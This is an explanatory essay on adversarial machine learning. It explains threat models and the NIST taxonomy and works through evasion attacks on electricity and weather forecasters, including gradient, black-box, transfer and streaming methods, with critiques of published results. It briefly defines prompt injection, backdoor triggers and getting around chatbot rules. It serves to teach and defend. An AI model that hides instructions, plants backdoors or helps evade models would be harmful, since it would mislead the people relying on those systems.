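# Security risks of machine learning in business, policy and scientific decisions: an introduction to adversarial machine learning

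## Why is a model that predicts well not necessarily secure?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning system finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions. Organisations use those predictions to make decisions, such as whether a bank should lend, whether a grid operator should start up a power station, or whether a weather agency should tell a coast to evacuate. Somebody may gain from making such a prediction wrong, or from finding out what went into it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the subject as attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems. Stealing a bank's password is a matter for ordinary computer security, but a loan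 applicant can exploit the bank's model without a password by working out which entries on the form push it towards approval.

### What a model learns, and from what

The lender has records of many old loans. Each record contains the facts known at the time (income, debts, years at the same address), called features, and the outcome, repaid or not, called the label. In training, an algorithm searches for a formula that predicts labels from features with as little error as possible. In inference, the lender applies the formula to a new application to get a prediction, usually a probability of default, and converts it into a score. This is classification because the label comes from a short list of categories.

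The grid operator's model predicts tomorrow's demand in megawatts. This is regression, which means predicting a number on a continuous scale. A storm warning combines regression with classification, because the model forecasts wind speeds and the agency issues a warning only if the forecast passes a threshold.

The loss measures a model's error. For demand, a common choice is the square of the difference between the forecast and the true value. A forecast of 950 megawatts against a true 1,000 gives a loss of 50² = 2,500, and doubling the difference quadruples the loss. For credit, a common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model put the chance of default at 10% and the borrower defaulted, the loss is about 2.3. If it had put the chance at 90%, the loss would be about 0.1.

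Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early attempt to put the field in order, write the model as a function h with adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters. Given n past cases, each with features xᵢ and label yᵢ, training sets the parameters so as to make the average loss small:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The lender cares about something slightly different, the expected loss. That is the average over every application that might come in, weighted by how often each kind does:

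expected loss = E[loss(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

D is the probability distribution that governs how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Nobody knows D, so nobody can compute the expected loss. Instead, the modeller holds back some of the old records as a test set and measures the loss, or the share of correct answers, on those. A good result is evidence that the model has learned something beyond the particular cases in its training data.

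### An average over honest cases

However, the test set consists of old records, while the model will be used on new applicants. Papernot and colleagues explain that training data, test data and the data the model receives in use are all assumed to come from the same distribution D. This is roughly true for honest applicants in an ordinary year, but false for a person who chooses the input with the model in mind. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to this failure. The attacker changes the distribution during training or inference, so that the training distribution no longer matches the one the model meets in use.

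There is a further problem, which would remain even if D never moved. An average can hide a disaster in a rare corner. Suppose a credit model gets 95% of applications right, but there is an odd combination of entries, found in one honest applicant in a million, for which it always approves and always should decline. Call that corner R and its probability p. Then

expected error = p × (error inside R) + (1 − p) × (error outside R)

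When p is one in a million, the first term is negligible however badly the model does inside R. A test set of 10,000 old applications has only about a 1% chance of containing an application from R. But if a fraudster finds out about R and files every application from there, p is 1 and the error is 100% for those applications. The model has not changed, and the 95% figure was correct for the people whose records were in the test.

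PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), the standard theoretical guarantee in this area, has the same limitation. Given enough data, the trained model's expected loss will very probably be close to the best available, but the guarantee covers only the expected loss. Papernot and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a model could be 100% accurate and still wrong on a great many inputs if those inputs have probability zero under D.

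A security analyst therefore needs a different number, the largest loss an opponent can cause with the changes available to them. The analyst cannot estimate this loss from test records that no opponent has altered, and raising accuracy does not reliably reduce it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, the ability to withstand such attacks. Papernot and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for learning from limited data, but they leave open whether the trade-off is unavoidable in practice.

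### Error, drift and attack

Many wrong predictions involve no attacker. A borrower with a good record may lose a job, or a cloud bank may arrive two hours late, and the expected loss already includes such errors. Drift occurs when D itself changes without anyone targeting the model, for example when households install heat pumps and the winter demand curve changes shape, or when a recession alters who applies for loans. An attack requires intent. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) distinguishes inherent risk, such as errors and implementation flaws, from adversarial risk, meaning deliberate actions by motivated people. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly leave plain inaccuracy out of their report.

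In theory, drift and attacks look much the same, because both expose the model to data from a distribution it did not learn. The practical difference is that an attacker chooses the change for its effect on the model's output, and chooses again after the defender responds.

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, but if an attacker has written some of that data, retraining can corrupt the model. Systems that update themselves continuously are especially exposed. Papernot and colleagues describe attackers who gradually alter such a model by feeding it crafted inputs while it runs. Defenders of spam filters and network intrusion detectors had already seen this often by 2016.

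It is hard to distinguish an attack from an ordinary error by looking only at a model's output. A demand forecast that comes in 5% low looks the same whether the cause was a cold snap or a tampered meter. Vassilev and colleagues list detecting an attack in progress among the field's open challenges. They cite a result by Tramèr that detecting manipulated inputs is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so building a detector is no easier than building a robust classifier. Evidence of intent probably has to come from elsewhere, such as access logs, a second sensor that disagrees, or a person with a motive.

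### Where an attacker can reach the pipeline

Papernot and colleagues argue for examining the whole data pipeline around a model, because the learning algorithm is only one part of it.

Almost all the data collected for training comes from outside the organisation that trains the model. The lender buys repayment histories and takes the rest from forms that applicants fill in. The grid operator uses meter readings and weather feeds, and the weather agency uses observations from satellites, buoys and aircraft. Someone who can insert or edit training records has what Vassilev and colleagues call training data control, and can mount a poisoning attack, which alters the training data so that the trained model is wrong. This control is often only partial. A borrower chooses what to write on the form, but the label depends on whether the loan is repaid, a restriction that Vassilev and colleagues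 classify as "label limit".

During training, an attacker can target the code or the model itself. An attacker with source code control might alter the learning algorithm, its random number generator or a third-party library. One with model control can change the parameters directly, and this doesn't always require breaking in. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together by sending updates to a central server, as banks might if they cannot pool customer records. Any participant can send a bad update. An organisation might also download a model that someone else trained. Vassilev warns that several common file formats let whoever made the file run code of their choosing on the machine that opens it. Inspecting the parameters does not help much, because people cannot tell from the numbers alone what a model will do.

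In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the live inputs to a deployed model so that it predicts wrongly. This does not require access to the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the model during training so that it behaves differently only when an input contains a chosen trigger, then supplies that trigger after the model is deployed.

Anyone who can submit inputs to a model and see its outputs has query access. Customers of a cloud prediction service have it by design. A loan applicant has limited access, one application at a time, and a broker who files hundreds has more. An outsider can use the outputs to build a substitute that performs about as well as the original (model extraction) or to work out whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference). In an energy-latency attack, the attacker submits inputs that make the model use unusual amounts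 of computation, which slows the service for everyone else.

The last step is the decision, when a rule or a person acts on the model's output. Papernot and colleagues include tampering with outputs in the attack surface. An attacker may need only an ordinary computer intrusion to do this, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. The decision rule also matters for the other attacks, because it determines how far an attacker has to move a prediction. If the lender declines anyone above an 8% chance of default, an applicant at 8.3% has to lower the prediction by only 0.3 percentage points, a much smaller change than making a bad borrower look like a good one.

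### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Papernot and colleagues measure the security of any system against a threat model, and without one, calling a system "secure" means very little. A credit model may be safe from attacks by applicants but vulnerable to the firm that supplies its data.

An attacker's goals fall under the classical headings of computer security. An attack on integrity makes the model give predictions that suit the attacker, such as an approval. An attack on availability deprives others of useful predictions, either by overloading the service or by poisoning the model until its predictions are worthless. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or its training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this last goal "privacy" but acknowledge that the rest of the security profession calls it "confidentiality".

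The terms for what an attacker knows are even less consistent. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, and a black-box attacker sees only its answers. But Vassilev and colleagues use white-box to mean full knowledge, including the training data, whereas Papernot and colleagues use it for an attacker with *some* information about the model or its data. Gray-box covers everything in between, so an attack that one paper calls white-box may be gray-box in another. A typical gray-box attacker knows which features the model uses and has similar data to practise on. Vassilev and colleagues name finance, healthcare and cybersecurity as fields where knowing the features makes a difference.

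Few real attackers know all the details of the model they are attacking. Vassilev and colleagues explain that these "white-box" attackers are still worth studying as a worst case, because a defence that holds against someone who knows everything should also hold against someone who knows less. They cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which 100 of 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain turned out to be adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, which took no sophisticated computation.

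However, a model may not stay secret. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since a good copy gives a black-box attacker most of what a white-box attacker has.

Applied to the lender, the grid and the storm, the scheme might give the following. The cases are invented for illustration.

| Decision | Attacker and goal | Knowledge | What the attacker can do |
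|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | An applicant wants an approval (integrity) | Black-box: sees offers and refusals | Change some entries on one application |
| Credit score | A competitor wants a copy of the model (confidentiality) | Black-box | Submit many queries |
| Demand forecast | A power trader wants one hour's forecast too high (integrity) | Gray-box: knows the inputs and the type of model | Falsify readings from a batch of meters |
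| Storm warning | A hostile state wants forecasts nobody can rely on (availability) | White-box: the agency has published its model | Corrupt observations from some stations |

A table like this suggests defences that don't involve machine learning. For example, without changing the model, a lender can check stated income against tax records so that applicants no longer control that entry.

### The NIST taxonomy

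Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The broadest division is between predictive and generative systems. Predictive systems, such as the lender's and the grid operator's, output a class or a number and mainly face evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Generative systems produce new content such as text or images. They are also vulnerable to poisoning, as well as to attacks through language. A user can word requests to get around a chatbot's rules, and an outsider can use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a language model processes and then follows.

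Attackers of generative systems may also have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that the developer has placed on the output. A demand forecast has no such restrictions. The split between predictive and generative systems is not entirely clean, since generative models also do predictive work such as judging whether a review is favourable. But the distinction is useful, and most industrial applications were still predictive when Vassilev and colleagues wrote.

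NIST published the first edition of the taxonomy in January 2024 and the finalised version in March 2025. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the revision renamed the "abuse" class "misuse", added a standardised index of attacks, and expanded the treatment of supply chains and of AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools. Vassilev described the report in 2025 as "maintained annually" and listed the next edition as "e202X". That schedule has slipped, as no later edition has turned up. In late 2026 the official catalogue page still listed the March 2025 text by Vassilev and colleagues as final, with a June 2025 note about an error awaiting correction.

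The report is voluntary guidance. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside the question a manager would probably ask first, which is how an organisation should decide whether to use a model, given the attacks and the limits of the defences. They also do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, which they say depends too much on the application.

### From spam filters to neural networks

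Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest known evasion attacks to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but that paper concerned malicious errors in training examples, which is closer to poisoning. Practical attacks began with spam. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine learning spam filter could defeat another by automatically learning which words to add to a message so that the other filter would let it through.

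A linear spam filter, of the kind used at the time, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose "refinance" has a weight of +3 and "free" +2, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 4. A message with both words scores 5 and is blocked. Adding "meeting" and "regards", at −1 each, lowers the score to 3, so the message gets through, though the human reader sees the same sales pitch. That year, Dalvi and colleagues formally analysed the contest between filter and spammer as a game in "Adversarial Classification", and Lowd and Meek also studied attacks on linear filters.

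"Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" (Barreno and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished model, whether the attack violates integrity or availability, and whether it has a specific target. The NIST report keeps much of this scheme. Poisoning was mostly theoretical until researchers demonstrated it against a system that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and against spam filters in 2008.

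In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently showed that more flexible models can be misled as linear ones can, though many researchers had hoped they would resist. Both groups used much the same idea. Training a neural network relies on the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, so the mathematics used to train the model also helps to mislead it. Biggio and colleagues attacked linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. The literature then grew rapidly, and by July 2024 Vassilev and colleagues had counted more than 11,354 papers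 since 2021.

### What is standard and what is still emerging

After twenty years, the field has a working vocabulary and some rules of conduct. Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. They adopted this rule after stronger attacks defeated a long series of defences soon after publication.

Security practice lags well behind research on these flaws. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, the numbers security teams use to track known software flaws. These numbers matter because when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "has a CVE number". A programming mistake in a machine learning library gets a number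 without difficulty. A weakness in the learning algorithm itself is a poor fit for the system, which had rarely dealt with flaws in algorithms since a cryptographic algorithm failed around 2008. Spring and colleagues also found no clear line of communication between the researchers who knew about such flaws and the people running the systems.

Some of that has changed since 2020, but less than one would hope. Slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* in January 2026 report that security and AI practitioners use different terms, share little training and lack a common taxonomy, two years after NIST first published one. This complaint covers AI and cybersecurity broadly, not just attacks on models. NIST still listed security controls specifically for prediction and classification systems among its projects. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*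 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) had reached only a preliminary draft the month before the workshop. Guidance on what to do after an attack is further off. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to adapt NIST's incident-response manual to cover, among other things, incidents involving training data and models.

The field is still emerging mainly because most of its defences lack proofs. Modern cryptographic schemes often come with a formal proof that they are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so most defences are used because they seem to work. There are also no reliable benchmarks, so different papers test defences under different assumptions and buyers cannot easily compare them.

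Vassilev's slides go further and state that impossibility results make security "intractable", which is a stronger claim than the NIST report supports. The results cited in the report limit particular kinds of defence, such as detectors that must catch every forbidden output, and Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing before deployment. Such testing can close off many routes of attack and make the rest require more resources than most attackers are willing or able to commit.

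## How can small changes to the input move a forecast?

Evasion attacks change only a model's inputs. The easiest forecast to move this way is a weighted sum of past readings. Attacks on neural networks use much the same arithmetic, so this case is worth working through by hand first.

### A weighted sum

Suppose the grid operator predicts the next hour's demand from the last 24 hourly readings, x₁ to x₂₄:

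ŷ = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₄x₂₄ + b

Here ŷ is the forecast and b is a constant. Each weight w is the change in the forecast when one reading rises by one megawatt. If an attacker adds a small amount δᵢ to each reading, the forecast moves by w₁δ₁ + … + w₂₄δ₂₄.

The attacker has a perturbation budget, written ε. No reading may change by more than ε, perhaps because a larger change would set off an alarm. To push the forecast up as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every reading with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every reading with a negative one. Every product is then positive, and

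largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₄|)

Reversing all the signs pushes the forecast down by the same amount.

Suppose every reading is 1,000 megawatts, b is zero, 17 of the weights are +0.1 and the other seven are −0.1. The weights add up to 1, so the forecast without tampering is also 1,000 megawatts. An attacker who can change each reading by 1%, or 10 megawatts, can move the forecast by 24 × 0.1 × 10 = 24 megawatts, which is 2.4%.

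Meters that nobody has tampered with also make errors. If each reading had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1%, the resulting shift in the forecast would have a standard deviation of √24 × 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.49%, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. The attacker's changes are no larger than these ordinary errors, but the attacker chooses their signs so that they all move the forecast the same way. If every reading were wrong by exactly 1% in a random direction, the errors would match the attacker's pattern about once in 17 million tries.

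An operator who tests the model by adding random noise to its inputs will therefore greatly underestimate how far an attacker can move the forecast. The underestimate grows with the number of inputs. For n weights of equal size, the attacker's shift grows in proportion to n, but the random shift grows only in proportion to √n. With a day of hourly readings (24 inputs), the attacker can move the forecast 4.9 times as far as typical noise does, and with a week of them (168 inputs), 13 times as far.

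A cap on the change to each reading is only one way to set an attacker's budget. Someone who has broken into three meters can make large changes to those three readings but can't change any others. A loan applicant can alter some entries on a form but not a repayment record held elsewhere. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limit both the share of readings that the attacker may change and the size of each change. In the example above, an attacker who controls a quarter of the readings can shift the forecast by 0.6%.

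Researchers also define ε in different ways. An ε of 0.1 may mean a tenth of each reading, a tenth of the series' full range or a tenth of its variance, so readers can't compare two experiments by ε alone.

### Following the gradient

A neural network has no fixed weights on its inputs, because the effect of the 3 pm reading depends on all the others. Close to any given set of readings, though, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and the gradient supplies the weights. If L is the loss that the attacker wants to increase, and g is its gradient with respect to the inputs, then for small changes

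L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

This is the earlier problem with g in place of w, so it has the same solution:

δ = ε × sign(g)

The sign function returns +1 where the gradient is positive and −1 where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for images in 2014. It requires little computation because the attacker calculates the gradient only once.

However, the approximation is only good near the starting point. By the time the readings have moved by the full ε, the gradient may have changed direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

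δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α × sign(∇L(x + δₖ)) )

Here k counts the steps, α is the size of each step, and the projection Π brings any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. With a budget of 10 megawatts and steps of 3, four upward steps would raise a reading by 12 megawatts, and the projection reduces that change to 10. Although the method is named for gradient descent, the attacker moves up the gradient. Defenders use the same procedure in adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data.

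PGD also begins from a random point inside the budget. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, describe this as a way to avoid getting stuck. In forecasting, the random start has a more basic use, which is to give the attack a direction to follow. An attacker who doesn't know the future often tries to move the forecast away from the model's own clean forecast. Before the input is changed, the squared difference between the two forecasts is zero and so is its gradient, so FGSM can't take a first step without a random start.

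Zhang and colleagues used PGD to attack time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on many kinds of series so that a company can use one on its own data without further training. The attack took 300 steps on windows of 128 readings, across eight datasets that included electricity, solar power, weather and retail sales. It increased the error of one model, TimesFM, by about 15 times its original value on the least affected dataset and 49 times on the most affected. On the electricity data, TimesFM's error increased by 27 times its original value, while the errors of the other three models attacked this way (TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai) increased by 18% to 31%.

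The "50 times" figure in the paper's summary therefore applies to only one model. The changes were also too large to call "minimal", as the paper does. The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input. On a series rescaled to have a variance of 1, the largest budget lets the attacker move a reading by a full standard deviation, which an engineer looking at a chart would probably notice.

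A low error increase under PGD doesn't prove that a model is robust either. On all eight datasets, an attack that used no gradients damaged TimeMoE more than PGD. A white-box attacker can run that attack too, so the gradient must have been a poor guide to the most damaging changes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network and may interrupt the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert their inputs into discrete steps, which limits gradient attacks in a similar way.

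### Attacking a model from outside

A black-box attacker can't compute the target model's gradient, but can obtain a substitute, a different model that does the same job, run a gradient attack on it and give the altered readings to the target. This works when the two models depend on their inputs in similar ways. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) lists substitutes as one of the two usual methods for black-box attackers. The other is evolutionary search, which improves perturbations by trial and error.

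Su and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when it is built on one model and used against another. They tested four forecasting networks with different designs (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer), using each in turn as the substitute for the other three. The models forecast 96 time steps from the previous 96, and the attacker could change each reading by up to 10% of its value. With full access to the target model, the attack raised the mean squared error by an average of 10.9% on data from electricity transformers, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. Transferred attacks raised it by 6.5%, 8.0% and 2.1%.

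Some transfers backfired, such as the perturbations designed on TimesNet that made SegRNN's traffic forecasts 2.7% better. The substitute models were also trained on the same data as their targets. An outsider may not have that data, so real transfers could well be less effective.

The other method is to query the target model itself. In the simplest version, the attacker changes one reading slightly, requests a new forecast and checks whether the loss went up. Repeating this for every reading gives an estimate of the gradient, which takes 129 queries for a window of 128 readings. Zhang and colleagues allowed 500 queries, enough for almost four rounds, and found this the weakest of their attacks.

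SimBA, short for "simple black-box attack", did better. It picks a direction at random, keeps the step if the loss rises and otherwise steps the opposite way. Directions shaped like short bursts of oscillation, called wavelets, worked better than changing one reading at a time. How much an outsider can raise the error depends heavily on which model the utility uses. On the electricity data, SimBA raised it by 145% for TimesFM, 53% for TabPFN-TS, 37% for TimeMoE and about 5% for Moirai and Chronos, with no measurable increase for UniTS.

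In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked forecasting models including LLMTime, which writes past readings out as text and has a general language model such as GPT-4 continue the sequence, and TimeGPT, which learned from time series alone. The attacker tries to make the forecast resemble random noise. The attacker adds a small random signal to the input, checks whether the new forecast is closer to that noise or further from it, and uses the result to choose the final change, which is at most 2% of the dataset's average value.

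This is a crude method. In the formula as printed, the loss is a single number, so the comparison only settles whether to use the random pattern of signs or its exact opposite. It is a little surprising that it works at all, and sometimes it works well. Liu and colleagues compared it with plain random noise of the same intensity:

| Forecaster and data | Clean error | With random noise | Under attack |
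|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (LLMTime), Istanbul traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| Mistral (LLMTime), Istanbul traffic | 0.826 | 1.054 | 1.744 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimeGPT, Istanbul traffic | 1.890 | 1.848 | 1.918 |
| TimeLLM, transformer data | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.099 |

The errors are mean squared errors. In the first three rows, the attack does several times as much damage as the noise. In the fourth, the attack has almost no effect, and in the last, it does slightly less damage than the noise. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that attacks are "far more damaging" than noise holds for only some combinations of model and data.

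Another problem with the exchange-rate result is that a 2% error in a published rate would be easy to notice, since major currencies usually move by less than that in a day. The language models in the test are also several generations old. But the method is still used as a benchmark. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), which studies attacks on energy forecasts, lists it among the threats to TimeGPT and similar models.

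### What the attacker wants the forecast to be

An attacker who targets a forecast has to decide how wrong to make it and in which direction, whereas an attack on a classifier succeeds once the label flips. A power producer may want the demand forecast too high, and a large buyer may want it too low. To shift a single forecast ŷ, the attacker can change the input along the gradient of ŷ to push it up, or against the gradient to push it down. For a whole day of forecasts, the attacker chooses a target sequence y′ and brings the forecasts as close to it as the limit on input changes allows.

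Zhang and colleagues build these targets from the model's own forecast, with one formula:

target at step τ = a × (clean forecast at step τ) + c(τ)

Setting a to 1.1 and c to zero gives a target 10% above the original forecast. A negative a turns a rise into a fall. If a is 1, a steadily growing c moves the target further from the original at each later step, while a c that is non-zero at only a few steps changes just those hours. Attacks on the overall shape came closer to their targets than attacks on a few chosen steps. The power trader from the earlier example, who needs one particular hour to be wrong, therefore has a harder job than someone who wants to raise the forecast for the whole evening.

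In *Fre-CW*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask whether a better search can bring the forecast closer to the target. Instead of taking sign steps, their attack optimises the altered series directly, a method that Carlini and Wagner developed for images. It minimises the size of the change plus the squared distance between the forecast and the target. A further term uses a Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies, to compare the original and altered series and penalise changes that disturb the usual rhythm.

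They attacked PatchTST, a transformer, and DLinear, a linear model for which the weighted-sum argument holds. The attacker had full access and a budget of 0.25 on normalised data, and tried to move the forecast towards a target, the true future values raised by 10%. For PatchTST, the attack reduced the average distance between forecast and target from 0.216 to 0.086 on weather data and from 0.247 to 0.154 on electricity data. PGD reduced it to 0.125 and 0.185. Most of the improvement over PGD came from the direct optimisation, since the distances without the frequency term were 0.093 and 0.164.

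These figures measure how far the forecast was from the attacker's target, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. They don't measure how much worse the forecast became. Because Feng and colleagues construct the target from the true future, the attack may get closer to it partly by correcting the model's own mistakes. A real attacker doesn't know the true future and would have to aim at something like the model's forecast plus 10%.

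Many forecasters output a probability distribution instead of a single number. The attacker then chooses a statistic of the distribution, such as average demand or the value of a stock option, and moves its expected value towards a target. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) writes the attack as

minimise ‖ E[χ(Y₁, …, Y_τ)] − t ‖²

where Y₁ to Y_τ are the future values drawn from the model after the attacker has altered its input, χ is the statistic and t is the attacker's target. The choice of χ matters a lot in practice. If χ is 1 when demand exceeds the available supply and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of a shortage. An attacker could try to cut that probability from 5% to 1% while leaving the central forecast almost where it was, and an operator who checks only the central forecast would see nothing odd.

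The gradient is harder to obtain when the output is random. An attacker can write each draw as a mean plus a standard deviation times fixed noise, then differentiate the mean and standard deviation. Dang-Nhu and colleagues used this approach on electricity consumption forecasts in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020). With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.8, their attack could raise the median forecast by about 15% or lower it by about 20%. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, treats the tampering as a decision problem for the attacker and notes that little work covers forecasting compared with classification. Attacks on GenCast, an AI weather model that generates many possible futures, also have to shift a distribution.

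### One reading, many forecasts

A forecasting model in use runs repeatedly. The grid operator's model runs every hour on the latest 24 readings, so the 3 pm reading is the newest input at 3 pm, the second newest at 4 pm, and so on until it drops out a day later. Each of the 24 weights applies to it in turn. Adding a false 10 megawatts to the 3 pm reading raises some of those forecasts and lowers others.

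Each false reading affects 24 forecasts, and its total effect on them is its error times the sum of all the weights, which is 1 in the example. An attacker who wants every forecast to be too high can therefore raise them by only 1% on average over the long run, compared with 2.4% for one chosen hour.

Su and colleagues point out that most published attacks ignore the fact that a reading has the same value in every forecast that uses it. These attacks calculate a fresh perturbation for each window, so the 3 pm reading has one false value in the 4 pm forecast and a different one in the 5 pm forecast. Nobody can produce that by tampering with a meter. To measure how much the attacks depend on it, Su and colleagues tested them against the forecasting model TimesNet on traffic data. FGSM raised the mean squared error by 86% when a reading's false value could differ between windows, but by only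 3.8% when it had to stay the same. For several other attacks, the increase dropped from between about 60% and 105% to below 5%.

Su and colleagues' own method adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading and chooses one change to suit them jointly. It reached 15.5%, but the gap between that and 3.8% probably exaggerates its advantage. They made the older attacks consistent by picking one of the conflicting values at random for each reading, which a competent attacker would not do. The fall from 86% to 15.5% is more informative, and it suggests that attack results without the consistency restriction can overstate the danger several times over.

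The consistent attacks do modest damage on average. With full access, Su and colleagues found increases of 9.5% to 25.7% in the mean squared error. These correspond to a rise of roughly 5% to 12% in the root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the forecast. To achieve this, the attacker needed complete knowledge of the model and the ability to change every reading by a tenth. A single badly wrong forecast at a critical hour could still be serious, but an average over thousands of windows doesn't measure that risk.

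It is unclear whether longer input windows help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that extending the window from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold, but Su and colleagues found that attacks weakened as the window grew from 48 to 120. The two studies used different models and attack budgets. A longer window gives the attacker more readings to alter, but it may also give the model more unaltered context. Zhang and colleagues also found that the newest readings were consistently the most sensitive, so an attacker with limited access should alter those first.

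### Attacking data as they arrive

So far the attacker has had the whole window to work with. Whether that is realistic depends on where the tampering happens.

An attacker at the meter has to choose the false 3 pm reading at 3 pm and can't change it later. This matters little if the forecast is a weighted sum, because whether to raise or lower each reading depends only on the weights, so the attacker can plan a day of false readings in advance. Against a neural network, the best change at 3 pm also depends on later readings, so the attacker needs a way to forecast them. Gong and colleagues studied this problem in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019), where the attacker can observe only past data and alter only future data. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose each change from the data it had received so far.

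An attacker who alters readings as they pass from the database to the model has an easier task. All the readings in the window have already arrived, and the attacker can alter them afresh for each forecast, so the changes don't need to be consistent from one window to the next. But the stored readings will differ from those the model receives, and an operator who compares the two will discover the tampering.

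In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for streaming data. The target is a small convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead from minute-by-minute data, and the attacker knows its internals. The method calculates an interval that should contain the next value, and attacks when that interval is unusually wide compared with recent ones. It attacks fewer than 10% of the time steps.

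A wide interval means that the model is uncertain, but Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe it as a sign of confidence. Their own explanation is that intervals widen when demand is volatile and hard to predict. The attack therefore happens when the model is least certain, often during peaks in demand. That may still be a good time to attack, but not for the reason they give.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report errors up to 2.17 times as high on one household dataset and 2.42 times as high on data from 25 homes in Austin, Texas, compared with an attack that isn't selectively timed rather than with clean forecasts. They count only the time steps under attack, which are volatile ones when the forecast would have been worse anyway. Without the clean error for those same steps, readers can't tell how much of the difference the attack caused. The advantage also shrinks with larger attack budgets.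 On the first dataset, one iterative attack produced 2.17 times the error of the comparison attack at the smallest budget and 1.08 times at the largest.

The budgets were 5% to 15% of the range between the lowest and highest readings. For a home that peaks at 10 kilowatts and usually draws 1 kilowatt, even the 5% budget allows a change of half the usual reading.

The recent attacks compare as follows. "In transit" means that the attacker alters the window between the database and the model.

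| Attack | Access to the model | Budget | Use on live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, PGD | White-box | 0.25–1 × input variance, on 25–100% of readings | Possible in transit; needs no future values |
| Zhang and colleagues, SimBA | Black-box, many queries | Same | Possible in transit, if the queries finish before the forecast is due |
| Liu and colleagues | Black-box, queries | 2% of the dataset's mean | Possible in transit; needs no future values |
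| Feng and colleagues | White-box | 0.25 on normalised data | Not as tested, since the target uses the true future |
| Su and colleagues | White-box, or transfer from a substitute | 10% of each reading | Not as designed, since it uses true future values and later windows |
| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | White-box | 5–15% of the range, on under 10% of time steps | Designed for it, but the attacker needs a stand-in for the next true value |

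White-box access can be easy to get. Zhang and colleagues attacked the official released versions of their six models, which anyone can download. A utility that uses one of them unmodified can't keep its model secret, so its security depends on who can change or add to the data. An attacker usually has to break into a system to change meter readings, but only has to publish articles to reach a forecaster that collects news, as in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026).

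## How can a few bad records corrupt what a model learns?

A poisoning attack alters the data used to train a model. The attacker doesn't need to touch the learning algorithm, because it fits false records in the same way as true ones. If the attack works, the error stays in the model until somebody retrains it on clean records, whereas an evasion attack has to succeed again with every forecast.

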